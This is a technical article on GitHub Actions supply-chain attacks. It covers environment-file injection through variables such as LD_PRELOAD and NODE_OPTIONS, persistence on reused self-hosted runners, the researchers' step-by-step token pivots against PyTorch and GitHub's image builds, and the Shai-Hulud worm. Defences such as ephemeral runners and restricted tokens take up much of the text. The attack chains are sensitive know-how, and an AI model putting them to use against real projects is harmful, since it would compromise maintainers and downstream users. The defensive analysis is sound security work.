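Each line of GITHUB_ENV normally contains a name, an equals sign and a value. The runner reads the file after the step finishes, so the step that sets a variable can't use the new value. GitHub doesn't let the file overwrite the default variables whose names begin with GITHUB_ or RUNNER_, but it accepts almost any other name.

The weakness is that a line break ends one variable and begins another. GitHub's *Environment variable built from user-controlled sources*, a page in the documentation for its code scanner CodeQL, gives a harmless example. A workflow takes the text of a comment, replaces the word FOO with BAR, and saves the result in a variable called MYVAR. Someone then posts a comment with FOO on its first line and what looks like a variable on its second. The step writes this to GITHUB_ENV:

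```
MYVAR=BAR
NEW_ENV_VAR=MALICIOUS_VALUE
```

The workflow's author meant to set one variable, and the runner sets two. The second has no effect in this example because no program uses NEW_ENV_VAR, but the person who wrote the comment chose that name and could have chosen one that a program does use.

GITHUB_ENV has a second format for multiline values. The workflow chooses a marker, and the runner treats everything up to a line containing only that marker as the value. An attacker who can guess the marker can put it in the text to end the value early, then add variables of their own. GitHub warns about this and advises against using the format for arbitrary text. Yet its Bash example, directly below the warning, puts the fixed marker EOF around whatever a website returns. The PowerShell version generates a random marker, which is much safer.

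### Why setting a variable can amount to running code

Most variables are only data, such as a version number or the time of a build. Others tell a program what to load when it starts:

- LD_PRELOAD tells the Linux loader, which prepares programs to run, to load an extra library into each one.
- BASH_ENV names a file that the Bash shell runs before it runs a script.
- NODE_OPTIONS supplies extra settings to Node.js, the program that runs many GitHub actions.
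- PATH lists the directories the system searches when a script calls a program by name.

An attacker who can set one of these variables doesn't have to change the workflow's commands. When a later step runs its original command, the attacker's code runs as part of it, with that step's credentials. Adding a directory to the GITHUB_PATH file puts it at the front of the PATH search list for the rest of the job, so a program in that directory runs in place of any program with the same name further down the list.

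To use LD_PRELOAD, an attacker must first get a library onto the machine. NODE_OPTIONS can be enough on its own, which is why most of the early demonstrations use it.

### Untrusted text in the same job

An attacker can get a variable into a privileged step in three main ways, and only one of them needs a reused machine. The simplest is to supply text that an earlier step of the same job writes to GITHUB_ENV, as in the comment example. The attacker doesn't need to submit any code, and the approval rule for fork pull requests doesn't apply to comments or issues.

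*GitHub Widespread Injection* (Wilhelm, 2020), from Google's Project Zero security team, described several cases of this kind. At the time, a step could also set a variable by printing a set-env command to its log. The runner checked every line of output for such commands, so a workflow was at risk if it merely printed a stranger's text.

The code editor VS Code had a workflow that copied new issues into other repositories and printed their titles, so anyone could set an environment variable in that job by opening an issue with the right title. Wilhelm's test made a later step reveal the job's environment variables. GitHub's action for closing inactive issues also printed titles, but many projects used it in a job with only one step, so no later step would pick up the variable.

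An injected variable could let an attacker run code even if the vulnerable step was the last one in the job. Wilhelm found that an action for updating pull requests printed the pull request's description if the update failed. Projects used it together with actions/checkout, which runs a cleanup step at the end of the job. That cleanup step started with the injected variable and ran the attacker's code.

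Wilhelm also pointed out that an outsider could open a pull request between two existing project branches. Because this isn't a fork pull request, its job could have a write token. The outsider still writes the title and description, even though the arrangement looks safe because all the code belongs to the project.

### A file from an untrusted workflow

Many projects split the handling of a pull request into two workflows to keep untrusted code away from their secrets. The first builds the pull request's code without any secrets and uploads the result as an artifact, a file that GitHub stores for other jobs to download. When the first workflow finishes, GitHub starts the second, which comes from the project's own code and can have secrets. The second workflow still needs the pull request's number, which the first often passes to it in a file.

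Legit Security's *Google & Apache Found Vulnerable to GitHub Environment Injection* (September 2022) describes two repositories of Google's Firebase, a service for building apps, that worked this way. The second workflow published a preview of the proposed app so that maintainers could try it before merging. It read the pull request's number from the artifact and wrote it to GITHUB_ENV without checking that it was a number. A stranger could edit the first workflow in their pull request so that it uploaded a number followed by a line break and another variable. The later steps, which had the project's secrets, would then start with that variable set. Legit Security found a similar problem at Apache, and both organisations fixed their workflows.

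Legit Security found the mistake again at Google the next year. Its *How We Found Another GitHub Actions Environment Injection Vulnerability* describes two workflows in Orbit, a tool for finding why a program is slow. One had a token that could write to pull requests and a second credential that apparently belonged to a bot account. An attacker could have used the token to approve their own malicious pull request. Legit Security reported the problem on 17 May 2023, and Google removed the code five days later, saying the repository was old and no longer maintained.

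Orbit's workflows ran on GitHub-hosted machines, so the attack would have crossed from one job to another without any machine being reused. It still counts as task leakage because the developers had authorised the first workflow to pass a number to the second, but not to choose settings for the second workflow's programs. The state that survived was a file on GitHub's servers, so destroying both machines would not have removed it.

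### Files that feed every job on a reused machine

On a reused machine, job A can also change a file that supplies variables to later jobs. The change's effect on job B depends on when a program next reads that file.

GitHub's runner has a settings file called .env in its installation directory. In the code that White quotes, the listener reads this file when it starts and adds each variable to its own environment, which every worker it launches then inherits. GitHub's *Running scripts before or after a job* confirms that a change to .env takes effect only after the runner restarts. Job A can usually edit the file if jobs run under the runner's own account, but the edit doesn't affect job B that night unless the listener restarts first.

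The change may therefore take effect days later, when few people would connect it with job A. An operator who suspects a problem might reasonably kill every leftover process, clean the working directories and restart the runner, but the restart would activate the altered settings.

A code change by Haupert shows that the runner's setup script also saves the machine's search path in a file called .path. A change to this file should likewise take effect only after a restart.

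The .env file can also name scripts that the runner executes before or after every job. OpenSecura, an open-source project from Google, uses this feature in its published setup to keep the environment consistent between jobs. If an operator has already installed such a script and job A can edit it, the change affects job B without a restart. GitHub lets these scripts write to environment files, so an altered script could set variables for job B through GITHUB_ENV. In OpenSecura's setup, the runner would probably never load an altered .env file, because the machine shuts down when the runner's service exits and fetches its configuration again on startup.

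An attacker can't always depend on shell start-up files. Bash reads .bashrc when someone opens an interactive terminal, but steps on GitHub's runner don't load it by default, according to a reply to everops-alex in *self-hosted not using bashrc*, a question on GitHub's community forum. A workflow can load the file explicitly or ask for a login shell, which reads other start-up files. The person who asked the question had been advising colleagues to load .bashrc in their workflows because it set a long search path for several teams' tools. On a reused runner in that organisation, a change job A made to .bashrc would reach the next job that loaded it.

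A process left over from job A can avoid these delays. Training notes from KodeKloud list the runner's temporary directory during a job, including the files behind GITHUB_ENV and GITHUB_PATH, which anyone with access to the machine can see. A leftover process under the same account could probably find the file for job B's current step and add a line to it, which the runner would treat as if job B had written it. This is an inference from the files' location and ownership, and there doesn't seem to be a published demonstration. The process would also gain fairly little, since it can already read job B's files and alter what job B builds.

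The table shows when each change would affect job B on a reused Linux runner that executes every job under one account.

| What changes | When a program reads it | When job B is affected |
|---|---|---|
| Job A's GITHUB_ENV file | After the step that wrote to it | Never |
| The runner's .env file | When the listener starts | Only if the runner restarts first |
| The runner's .path file | Probably when the runner starts | Only if the runner restarts first |
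| A script that .env already names | Before or after every job | At its start or end |
| The .bashrc file | When a workflow loads it | Only if job B loads it |
| Job B's GITHUB_ENV file, through a surviving process | After job B's current step | From its next step |

Sharing a directory between jobs can make them fail even without an attacker. A GitLab bug report describes a customer whose pipeline jobs all shared one directory on a network drive, because each copy of the repository took up more than 2 GB and the tests produced another 10 GB. GitLab's runner kept its file of environment variables in that directory. If one job deleted the file just before another tried to read it, the second job failed. Nobody reported an injected variable, but the jobs clearly lacked the separation that the file's design relied on.

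### The end of the set-env command

Wilhelm reported the problem with printed commands (CVE-2020-15228) to GitHub on 21 July 2020, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Discloses Details of GitHub Actions Vulnerability*. On 1 October, GitHub (2020) announced that it would phase out set-env and its counterpart for PATH, and introduced the environment files to replace them.

Project Zero normally publishes a flaw after 90 days. It gave GitHub two more weeks, until 2 November. Neowin reports that the day before the deadline, GitHub asked for another 48 hours to notify more customers and set a date for disabling the commands. Project Zero refused and published the details. GitHub has since disabled set-env, according to Faultline's *GitHub Actions environment variable not persisted across steps*.

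People disagreed about how serious the flaw was. Neowin called it high-severity, and GitHub's announcement called it moderate. GitHub's advisory, which OSV's *Environment Variable Injection in GitHub Actions* (2020) reproduces, rated it low, at 3.5 out of 10. That score is based on an attacker who could read a little data but couldn't change anything. This is hard to reconcile with Wilhelm's report, because an attacker who can run code in a job with a write token can change the project.

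Wilhelm had suggested moving the commands out of the log and into a separate channel. The files do that, so printing a stranger's text no longer sets a variable. They don't help if the workflow itself writes that text to GITHUB_ENV, as Firebase's and Orbit's workflows did.

GitHub's own library for writing actions had a similar flaw. GitLab's *Advisories for Npm/@Actions/Core package* records that in 2022 the library's function for setting variables put a well-known marker around each value. An attacker who included the marker in their text could set other variables, so developers were exposed even if they used GitHub's function instead of writing to the file themselves.

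### Blocking variables by name

GitHub had also responded to Wilhelm's report by listing variables that set-env could not change. Legit Security found in 2022 that GitHub hadn't applied this list to the new files. When Legit Security reported this, GitHub declined to change it, saying that users were responsible for vulnerabilities in their own workflows. That position has some merit, because the runner can't distinguish a line in the file written by the workflow's author from one written by a stranger. But GitHub had told everyone to adopt GITHUB_ENV for safety.

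GitHub partly changed course in October 2023, announcing that workflows could no longer use GITHUB_ENV to set NODE_OPTIONS. Since version 2.309.0 of the runner, a step that tries to do so gets an error. Legit Security had used NODE_OPTIONS in its demonstrations, including the one for Orbit in July 2023.

Less than a year later, GitHub Security Lab (2024) showed how to attack another project without NODE_OPTIONS. Litestar, a Python framework for building web services, had a workflow that published previews of its documentation. The workflow read the pull request's number from an artifact, as Firebase's had. The researchers used LD_PRELOAD and put the library it needed in the same artifact, so the workflow itself downloaded the library to the machine. The next step ran Node.js to publish the pages, and Linux would have loaded the attacker's library into the Node.js process. An attacker could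 have obtained the credential for publishing previews and write access to issues and pull requests. GitHub Security Lab reported the flaw on 29 July, and an advisory followed on 9 August.

Blocking variable names one at a time is a weak defence because loaders, shells, language runtimes and build tools all have their own variables, and a project can install a new tool at any time. Wilhelm proposed allowing only listed names, which would stop the attacks on Litestar and Firebase, but doubted that this would be enough. Complex workflows also rely on ordinary variables, and overwriting one of those may still cause harm. Litestar's workflow, for example, used the pull request number to choose the folder where it published the preview, so someone who controlled only that expected value could have sent the pages to a different folder.

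Checking the value before writing it is more effective. A pull request number should contain only digits, and a workflow that rejects anything else prevents both the extra variable and the wrong folder. GitHub's CodeQL page recommends removing line breaks from single-line values and marking the end of multi-line values with a random marker.

Legit Security also recommends using step outputs instead of environment variables. An output is a named value that a later step receives only if the workflow refers to it, whereas every program in later steps normally receives the environment variables. If a stranger's text creates an extra output, no step will use it unless the workflow refers to that name. The stranger can still choose the value of the expected output, so the workflow should also check that value.

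None of these measures protects the runner's own settings on a reused machine. The code that White quotes loads any variable it finds in .env without checking the name against a list, so the ban on setting NODE_OPTIONS through GITHUB_ENV doesn't apply there. An operator could keep the settings where jobs can't write to them, but this takes care because the runner needs write access to its own directory to update itself and normally runs jobs under the same account.

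## The attacks on open-source projects' runners disclosed in 2023 and 2024

The runner attacks disclosed in 2023 and 2024 were demonstrations by security researchers, who reported the main ones to the projects' owners. Adnan Khan began with GitHub itself in July 2023. He and John Stawinski, a colleague at the security company Praetorian, then looked for the same weakness elsewhere. Khan explains in *Welcome to my blog* (adnanthekhan, 2023) that they chose organisations with bug bounty programmes, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws, and terms that protect researchers who follow the rules.

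The campaign produced dozens of reports and more than $250,000 in bounties, according to Praetorian's summary of a talk about it. One report earned $100,000, according to adnanthekhan's *BlackHat 2024 and DEF CON 32 Preview* (2024). Most public information about these attacks comes from the people who carried them out. They had an interest in showing how serious the problem was, so the distinction between the steps they took and those they only believed would work is important.

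### GitHub's own build machines

Khan's first target was actions/runner-images, the public repository for the disk images that GitHub's hosted runners start from. GitHub updates the images about once a week. Someone who could alter them could tamper with the builds of any project that used hosted runners, even if that project followed all of GitHub's security advice.

From February 2023, GitHub ran image builds for this repository on self-hosted runners that kept their state between jobs. The repository used the default approval rule. GitHub told its own customers not to use this kind of setup.

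*Self Hosted GitHub Runners*, Khan and Stawinski's slides for the 2024 Black Hat security conference, shows how quickly an unknown account could gain the ability to run workflows without approval. Khan created the account on 17 July 2023 and proposed a one-character correction the next day. GitHub merged it on 20 July, and the account had that ability from then on.

On 21 July Khan opened a second pull request. It changed a workflow that normally checked file formatting on a GitHub-hosted machine so that it ran on the machines that built the images. The job left another copy of GitHub's runner software running in the background, connected to a private repository that Khan controlled, so he could send it commands as if they were ordinary jobs. Six copies connected, three from the group of runners that built Linux and Windows images and three from the group for macOS.

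The pull request's job had few permissions, but GitHub also ran a scheduled build every night. That night's build started on one of the same machines and had a GITHUB_TOKEN with full write access. Khan read the token from the repository's settings. He also used the build's temporary scripts to get the credentials for vCenter, the VMware software that managed the virtual machines for the macOS images.

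On a Linux machine, Khan had mistakenly installed one of the programs inside the repository's directory, and the scheduled build deleted it overnight when it cleaned the directory. The programs he had installed elsewhere kept running.

Khan kept access to one runner for five days. He reported the flaw on 22 July, and GitHub began changing the repository within four days. In November GitHub closed the report as critical and paid him $20,000.

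Khan did not make full use of the credentials he had taken. He confirmed that the runner could reach vCenter's web page but didn't log in. He also didn't change GitHub's code, though he was confident that he could have. The repository had another workflow that approved and merged pull requests with a GitHub employee's credential. That workflow ran on a GitHub-hosted machine, which Khan's leftover programs could not reach, but a token with write access was enough to start it and influence the commands it ran.

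It is less certain that altered images would have reached GitHub's customers. Khan concedes that only GitHub knows whether it copied the images from these machines into production or used a separate internal process. Changing the source code would have avoided that uncertainty. Khan thought GitHub's reviewers would probably have missed a small change because the code changed so often, but he did not test this.

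### From one token to PyTorch's releases

PyTorch is a machine-learning framework that was created by Meta and now belongs to the Linux Foundation. In 2023 the project had more than 70 workflows and typically ran more than ten of them an hour, some on self-hosted machines.

Earlier that year, another researcher, Marcus Young, had run code on a single PyTorch runner and received $10,000 for reporting it. Young didn't show what else an attacker could do from there. When Khan and Stawinski examined PyTorch that summer, it still reused runners and let previous contributors run workflows without approval.

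They corrected a typo in a documentation file, then opened a pull request that left their own copies of GitHub's runner software on three of PyTorch's machines. What followed took them well beyond those machines:

1. They waited until one of the project's own jobs ran on a machine they controlled, and took its GITHUB_TOKEN. The token could write to the repository and start workflows.
2. They wanted two personal access tokens that belonged to PyTorch's automated accounts. The workflow that used them ran only on GitHub-hosted machines, so waiting for it would have been useless. A GITHUB_TOKEN can't change a workflow file, but this workflow also ran a script kept elsewhere in the repository. With another stolen GITHUB_TOKEN, they created a branch containing an altered script and started the workflow on that branch.
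3. GitHub ran the workflow on a clean machine and supplied the two personal access tokens, which the altered script passed to the researchers. The tokens gave access to more than 93 repositories, including private ones, and administrative control of several.
4. They used a similar method to get keys for PyTorch's account at Amazon Web Services (AWS). These keys could list and write to the storage that held PyTorch's releases.

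Only the first step was task leakage. In the second and third steps, the GitHub-hosted machine held nothing left over from an earlier job, so wiping it more thoroughly would have made no difference. Those steps worked because the project had given its ordinary jobs a token that let its holder choose what a more privileged job would run.

Khan and Stawinski proved their write access by changing the title of a PyTorch release on GitHub to include Stawinski's name. They did not upload altered software or add code to the main branch. Branch protection required a second account to approve changes to that branch, but they believed they could have met this requirement by using one automated account to propose a change and another to approve it. Earlier pull requests suggested that this would work.

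The number of people a poisoned release would have reached is also unknown. The pair confirmed that they could write to the AWS storage, but never found out which download sites or users got PyTorch from it.

SecurityWeek's *New Class of CI/CD Attacks Could Have Led to PyTorch Supply Chain* reports that the researchers gained broad access in the hope that it would prompt a quick response. Other researchers had previously reported running code on self-hosted runners, and the owners had often been unsure how to interpret those reports.

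### The dispute over PyTorch's fix

Meta responded slowly. Khan and Stawinski reported the attack on 9 August 2023, and on 16 October Meta told them it considered the problem mitigated. They replied the same day that they disagreed. In December Meta repeated its position, explained what it had changed, and paid $5,000 plus 10% for the delay. This was little more than half of what Young had received for running code on one machine, so these bounties are a poor guide to how serious an attack was.

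Stawinski published an account of the attack in January 2024. It called the fixes questionable but said the pair hadn't studied the new setup closely enough to judge it. They mainly objected that PyTorch had not simply required approval for every outside contributor.

PyTorch's *Document CI/CD security philosophy*, a later addition to the project's security policy, explains why the project reuses some runners. PyTorch's tests need graphics processors and other expensive machines, and keeping some runners non-ephemeral uses them efficiently. PyTorch acknowledges that unrelated pull requests can run one after another on such a runner and that one of them could leave something behind. It therefore tries to make sure that no job on a reused runner has anything worth stealing.

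- Every job that builds or uploads a release runs on a machine that PyTorch takes from the cloud for that job and gives back afterwards.
- Release builds start from nothing, without the shared cache that speeds up ordinary tests, because a hostile pull request might have corrupted it.
- The credentials for publishing packages are never in GitHub's secret storage, which adds a manual step to each release.
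- PyTorch doesn't publish binaries on its GitHub releases page, because anyone with write access could overwrite them.

This addresses the attack fairly directly. A write token stolen from a test job should no longer lead to the publishing credentials, and nobody should be downloading PyTorch from the page that Khan and Stawinski edited. But release builds are much slower than ordinary ones, and the protection depends on nobody later giving a valuable secret to a test job.

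PyTorch now requires approval for contributors who aren't members. To keep the number of approvals manageable, it readily gives regular contributors write access, which exempts them from the rule, and relies on branch protection to keep them from changing releases. An attacker who took over one regular contributor's account could therefore still leave a program on a test runner, but would find less there than Khan and Stawinski did.

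### TensorFlow, Scroll and Haskell Language Server

TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning framework, had much the same weakness, but nobody exploited it. Praetorian's *TensorFlow Supply Chain Compromise via Self-Hosted Runner Attack*, published in January 2024, says the company decided against an attack because it might disrupt Google's systems. Praetorian instead used the project's public workflow files and logs to work out what an attack could have done.

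The same runner appeared in the logs of several workflows, so it was probably non-ephemeral. The logs also included a previous contributor's pull request that had run without approval. One later job on that runner had a token that could upload files to TensorFlow's releases page. Another used the credential for publishing TensorFlow on PyPI, the site most Python developers install packages from. Praetorian concluded that an attacker who stayed on the runner could steal both the token and the credential.

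Google accepted the report on 14 August 2023, two weeks after receiving it. TensorFlow began requiring approval for all fork pull requests and gave workflows on self-hosted runners read-only tokens. Praetorian praised Google for understanding the risk without a demonstration.

The demonstrations Vincent published for the security company Synacktiv in July 2024 fall between those two extremes. At Scroll, a blockchain company, a pull request ran commands on two self-hosted runners and sent back details of the machines, such as their running processes and network addresses. On one of them, the runner's account could gain administrator rights without a password.

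Vincent judged that an attacker could have left a program behind to wait for another job, though he didn't do so himself, because a benchmarking workflow on the first runner fetched the code with a token that would have had write access. That workflow also logged in to another server, which might have let the attacker get further into Scroll's network.

The second project was Haskell Language Server, which adds Haskell support to code editors. Its runner built the project's Linux releases. Vincent's job ran in a container, but the container didn't isolate it from the host because the pull request defined the container's settings and gave it access to the host's entire disk. The job could list the host's home directories, the administrator's files and a file named token.txt.

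Vincent again thought it was possible to install a lasting backdoor and steal tokens from release jobs, but he did neither. He mentions no response from either project.

| Case | Entry point | What survived the job | Later privileged job | Authority gained | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| runner-images | Pull request after a merged one-character fix | Copies of GitHub's runner software | Nightly image build | **Taken:** write token and vCenter credentials. **Judged possible:** changing the images' source code | Changes to the repository within four days, details not public |
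| PyTorch | Pull request after a merged typo fix | Copies of GitHub's runner software | Project workflow with a write token | **Taken:** write token, access to more than 93 repositories, AWS keys. **Judged possible:** adding code to the main branch | Single-use machines for releases, approval for non-members, publishing credentials kept out of GitHub |
| TensorFlow | Pull request after a typo fix (not attempted) | Background process (not attempted) | Test and publishing jobs | **Taken:** nothing. **Judged possible:** write token and PyPI credential | Approval for all fork pull requests, read-only tokens on self-hosted runners |
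| Scroll | Pull request | Nothing left behind | Benchmarking job (not attacked) | **Taken:** details of two machines. **Judged possible:** write token, access to other servers | None reported |
| Haskell Language Server | Pull request that mounted the host's disk | Nothing left behind | Release job (not attacked) | **Taken:** listings of the host's files. **Judged possible:** tokens, lasting access | None reported |

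### Which safeguard would have been enough?

Khan and Stawinski attribute the danger to a combination of three gaps: the default approval rule, a non-ephemeral runner on a public repository, and a token or secret with too much authority. Each gap alone is only a lapse in good practice. Fixing any one of them would not necessarily have protected every project, and the cases differ considerably in this respect.

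Requiring approval for all outsiders would have stopped each of these pull requests from running code automatically. The setting is free, and Khan recommends it as the easiest fix. A maintainer could still approve a harmful pull request, but the attacker would have to get hostile code past a reviewer, which is far harder than correcting a typo.

Khan and Stawinski sum up the weakness of the default rule as "Becoming a Contributor is Not a Security Boundary". In the blog post *14th January 2024*, the developer Simon Willison (2024) suggests that GitHub could at least make it clearer when a maintainer's approval also covers the contributor's later runs. A clearer message would help, though a busy maintainer might still give it little thought when the change is a single character.

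The protection from approval also depends on how carefully maintainers review each run. PyTorch had about 3,500 contributors at the time, and a maintainer who approves runs all day will probably read the later ones less carefully. PyTorch addressed this by exempting more people from approval, which reduces both the work and the protection.

A read-only GITHUB_TOKEN would have stopped the attack on PyTorch at its second step. Khan and Stawinski could still have stayed on the test machines, but they couldn't have created the branch or started the workflow that held the personal access tokens. They also couldn't have obtained the AWS keys by the method they used.

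A read-only token would have protected GitHub less. It would have stopped Khan from changing the source code, but he would still have taken the vCenter credentials, which were in the build's own scripts. TensorFlow's PyPI credential was also exposed to anything left on the runner, whatever the token's permissions. So of TensorFlow's two fixes, the approval rule was the one that protected its packages on PyPI.

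A job that publishes software needs permission to publish it, so projects can't make every credential read-only. Khan and Stawinski advise them to keep testing and publishing on separate runners. They also recommend deployment environments, a GitHub feature that can withhold secrets from a job unless it runs on a protected branch. If PyTorch had kept its personal access tokens in an environment restricted this way, the workflow would not have received them when it ran on the researchers' new branch.

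Using a fresh machine for every job would have prevented the first theft in both attacks that Khan completed and in the one that Praetorian planned. In all three, a program from the pull request had to still be on the machine when a more privileged job started. If the machine had been discarded, the program could not have stolen a write token, and the PyTorch attack would have ended before the token's permissions mattered.

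But some of the danger didn't depend on a later job. Khan's program could reach vCenter's web page from inside GitHub's network. A job on a fresh machine in the same place could have done so too while it ran, though it would have lacked the password. At Scroll, Vincent's commands collected details of the internal network during the pull request's own job.

The Black Hat slides also describe a case involving DeepSpeed, Microsoft's library for training large machine-learning models. The researchers used a pull request to get onto a machine inside Microsoft's network, where they saw a way to attack other systems with a developer's privileges. Because that risk came from the runner's position in the network, a new machine in the same position with the same access would have carried it too.

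In the other case, which involved the chipmaker Intel, Khan didn't need to fix a typo. A workflow ran code from a fork while holding a personal access token, so the fork's code could take the token within a single job. Further mistakes inside the company eventually gave him administrator rights over 16,321 restricted repositories. The reused runner helped by giving him a network address that Intel's systems trusted, but it wasn't how he got the first token, and a fresh machine wouldn't have protected that token.

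The Intel slides also report that 79% of active personal access tokens in two of the company's GitHub organisations had no expiry date, which can make stolen tokens especially useful to an attacker.

A fresh machine for each job is the most dependable of the three safeguards against leakage between jobs, since it doesn't rely on a maintainer spotting a problem or on someone having set every permission correctly. Requiring approval would probably have prevented more of the cases overall, because it applies before a stranger's code runs. A read-only token alone would not have protected a project if any later job on the machine held a valuable secret.

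### Shai-Hulud's rogue runners

Criminals have since used GitHub's runner software themselves. Shai-Hulud is a worm (a malicious program that spreads by itself) that moves through npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages. GitHub's *Strengthening supply chain security* (2025) describes a campaign in several waves that relied on stolen credentials and scripts that run when someone installs a package. The Hacker News (2025) reported that the second wave, in November 2025, affected more than 25,000 repositories.

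Pellitteri and Lo Prete (2026) analysed that wave for the security company Sysdig in *How threat actors are using self-hosted GitHub Actions runners as backdoors*. When a developer installed an infected package, the worm searched the developer's machine for a GitHub token. If the token had enough permissions, the worm used it to create a public repository. It then installed GitHub's official runner software on the machine and registered the machine as a self-hosted runner for that repository, under the name SHA1HULUD.

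The worm also added a deliberately unsafe workflow to the repository. The attackers could then run commands on the victim's machine by opening a discussion there, according to Unit 42, the threat research group of Palo Alto Networks.

Khan's attack on GitHub also involved a second copy of the runner software, and Pellitteri and Lo Prete trace part of the worm's method to research that Praetorian published in 2022. The two attacks used the software for different reasons. Khan used his copy to wait on a shared machine for someone else's job with better credentials. Shai-Hulud had already found credentials on the victim's machine, so it didn't depend on another job, and the runner gave the attackers a way to come back.

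So the rogue runners are not a case of leakage between jobs. The victim's machine might be a developer's laptop that had never run a CI job, and resetting a project's real runners after every job wouldn't help that developer. If the infected machine was a single-use CI runner, destroying it would remove the rogue runner, but the worm might already have copied the credentials.

In the attacks that Pellitteri and Lo Prete observed, the rogue runner stopped when the machine restarted. They recommend checking an organisation's list of registered runners and its audit log for machines nobody recognises. That check may miss this worm, because the worm created its repository under the account of whoever owned the stolen token, which would often be a developer's personal account. An organisation would also have to look for the runner software on the machines.

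They also say there is no legitimate reason to change a process's tracking label as the worm did, but some developers did so to keep a build server running.

A later wave of attacks came much closer to the problem the researchers had demonstrated. On 11 May 2026, according to Akamai, attackers published malicious versions of packages from TanStack, a family of JavaScript libraries, by poisoning the project's CI cache and hijacking its genuine release workflow. This time the attackers used state that one job had stored in the cache and a more privileged job later loaded.

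## Ephemeral runners: what a fresh machine removes and what it leaves

Projects that want to stop reusing runners usually turn to ephemeral ones. "Ephemeral" can mean a registration that works once, a container that the operator replaces after each job, or a machine that the operator destroys along with its disk. A project with a single-use registration can still run job B on the disk that job A wrote to.

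### How GitHub limits a runner to one job

An ordinary registration, which puts a runner on the project's list, lasts until someone removes it. In September 2021 GitHub introduced a kind that ends after one job:

1. The operator installs the runner software on a machine and registers it as ephemeral.
2. GitHub assigns the runner one job.
3. When the job ends, GitHub removes the runner from the project's list.
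4. The operator wipes or destroys the machine.

GitHub does not wipe a self-hosted machine after removing an ephemeral runner's registration. According to GitHub's *Requirements for self-hosted runner machines*, operators can write their own automation to do this. An operator could instead use a short script to register the same machine again after each job without wiping it. GitHub would then list a new runner for every job, while the disk and user account stayed the same. A program that job A left running might still be running during job B, and the project's list of runners would not show it.

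Single-use registration helps against task hijacking, in which a job copies the runner's credential and an attacker's machine uses it to receive later jobs. If the credential works for only one job, job A gains little by copying it, because job A has already used it up. But the script that re-registers the machine needs its own credential, which for an organisation's runners can be a personal access token with administrative rights over the organisation. If job A can read that token, the project is worse off than before, because the token grants more access than the runner's credential did.

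In June 2023 GitHub added just-in-time runners, which make it easier to keep the credential for registering runners off the machine that runs the job. A program elsewhere requests a runner from GitHub and receives a configuration that works for one job. It passes the configuration to a new machine, so that machine never needs the authority to register runners. The machine starts the runner and does the job, and GitHub then removes the runner from its list. GitHub still warns that reusing hardware for just-in-time runners can expose information from earlier jobs.

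Actions Runner Controller (ARC), which GitHub made generally available later that month, automates the whole cycle on Kubernetes, a system for running containers across a group of machines. The operator defines a scale set, which GitHub's documentation page *Runner scale sets* describes as a group of identical runners. ARC detects when jobs are waiting for that set and starts a container for each job. Each runner takes a single job, and ARC then deletes its container.

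ARC normally leaves the host machine running. Job A's files disappear with its container unless the operator gave the container access to a directory on the host. A job that breaks out of its container can reach the host, where other jobs' containers run.

The table compares what remains after job A under each arrangement, assuming job A did not break out of its container or virtual machine.

| Left by job A | Registration used once | Container replaced | Machine and disk destroyed |
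|---|---|---|---|
| Files in the home directory | Remain | Gone, unless they are in a directory shared with the host | Gone |
| A background process | May remain | Gone | Gone |
| A container started through the host's Docker service | May remain | May remain | Gone |
| An altered entry in a shared cache | Remains | Remains | Remains |
| A stolen password | Still works | Still works | Still works |

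### Why the service has to enforce the limit

Before 2021, operators who wanted single-use runners used the `--once` option, which made the runner program stop after one job. GitHub's service received no signal that the runner was about to stop, so it sometimes assigned a second job before the program shut down. A user reported this as issue 510 in the runner's public repository, and FixGraph's *Ephemeral (single use) runner registrations* (2026) reproduces the report.

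The second job did not run on the used machine. It waited several minutes for a runner that had gone offline, then failed. The error message, which appears in Lightrun's *Ephemeral (single use) runner registrations*, advised the user to check the machine's network connection.

So the fault in issue 510 made builds unreliable but didn't leak anything. For security, the bigger weakness of `--once` is that the program enforcing it runs on the same machine as job A. A hostile job with enough access could restart the runner without the option, and GitHub would still assign it jobs. With a single-use registration, GitHub assigns the runner only one job, so restarting it wouldn't get it another.

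The same reasoning applies to runners that an operator adds and removes as demand changes. GitHub recommends ephemeral runners for such scaling because it can't always guarantee that a persistent runner won't receive a job while shutting down.

### How long a leftover program would wait

Suppose a project runs 40 privileged jobs a day on ten reused machines. If GitHub assigns the jobs evenly and each machine's jobs are evenly spaced, each machine runs four a day, one every six hours. If job A leaves a program on one of these machines, the next privileged job starts there within about six hours, or after three on average if job A is equally likely to finish at any time of day.

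Real schedules are less regular. GitHub sends a job to an idle runner that matches the job's requirements, so suppose instead that every privileged job has a one-in-ten chance of landing on the affected machine. If the jobs start 36 minutes apart, the chance that at least one lands there is about 65% over six hours (ten jobs) and more than 98% over a full day (40 jobs). Khan and Stawinski left programs on three of PyTorch's machines. An attacker with programs on three of the ten machines in this example would have a 97% chance of receiving at least one privileged job within six hours.

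Adding machines only delays the theft. With 20 machines and evenly spaced jobs, the longest wait rises to 12 hours, but the program can wait for days. A nightly wipe limits how long the program lasts, but if it were left in the morning, a privileged job would probably run on the same machine by evening.

Splitting the pool by trust works better. If the project reserves four machines for privileged jobs and six for pull requests, a program left by a pull request never shares a machine with a privileged job. It can still interfere with other pull requests. For instance, it could make a faulty change pass its tests, and a maintainer might merge the change as a result.

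Each of the four privileged machines now runs ten jobs a day. If a malicious program gets into one job, perhaps through a compromised library, it can reach the next job on that machine within 2.4 hours. If every job gets a fresh machine, no later job runs on the affected one, however the program got in.

A split pool also needs a way to keep pull requests off the privileged machines, because a stranger can edit the line of the workflow file that selects the runner. In March 2022 GitHub began letting organisations limit a group of runners to specific workflows. If an organisation reserves a group for its release workflow, jobs from other workflows can't run on those machines, even if their workflow files specify them.

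### IREE's two identities

IREE, a compiler for machine-learning models, uses one group of runners for proposed code and another for merged code. In both groups, the runner exits after a single job, which shuts down its virtual machine, so the next job starts on a fresh one. IREE's *GitHub Self-Hosted Runner Configuration*, which OpenSecura also publishes, describes this setup.

IREE's two groups of runners have different identities at Google's cloud service. Jobs that test proposed changes run under the identity with less access, which was never given the other group's permissions. Wiping a disk can't limit access this way, because a replacement machine with the same identity has the same access. Each group also has its own storage for passing files between jobs, and neither can open the other's.

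A runner needs a token to register or leave, and obtaining one requires very broad access to the organisation or repository. IREE considers that too much access to give a runner, so a separate service holds it and gives each runner only the narrower token.

The weak point is the labels that determine where a job runs. Any runner with all the labels listed for a job can take it. If a developer forgets the group label, the job may run in either group, and IREE can prevent this mistake only through careful writing and review. As a second check, a script on each machine runs before the job and rejects events that its group shouldn't handle, such as a pull request on a machine meant for merged code. No earlier job has run on the machine, so none can have altered the script.

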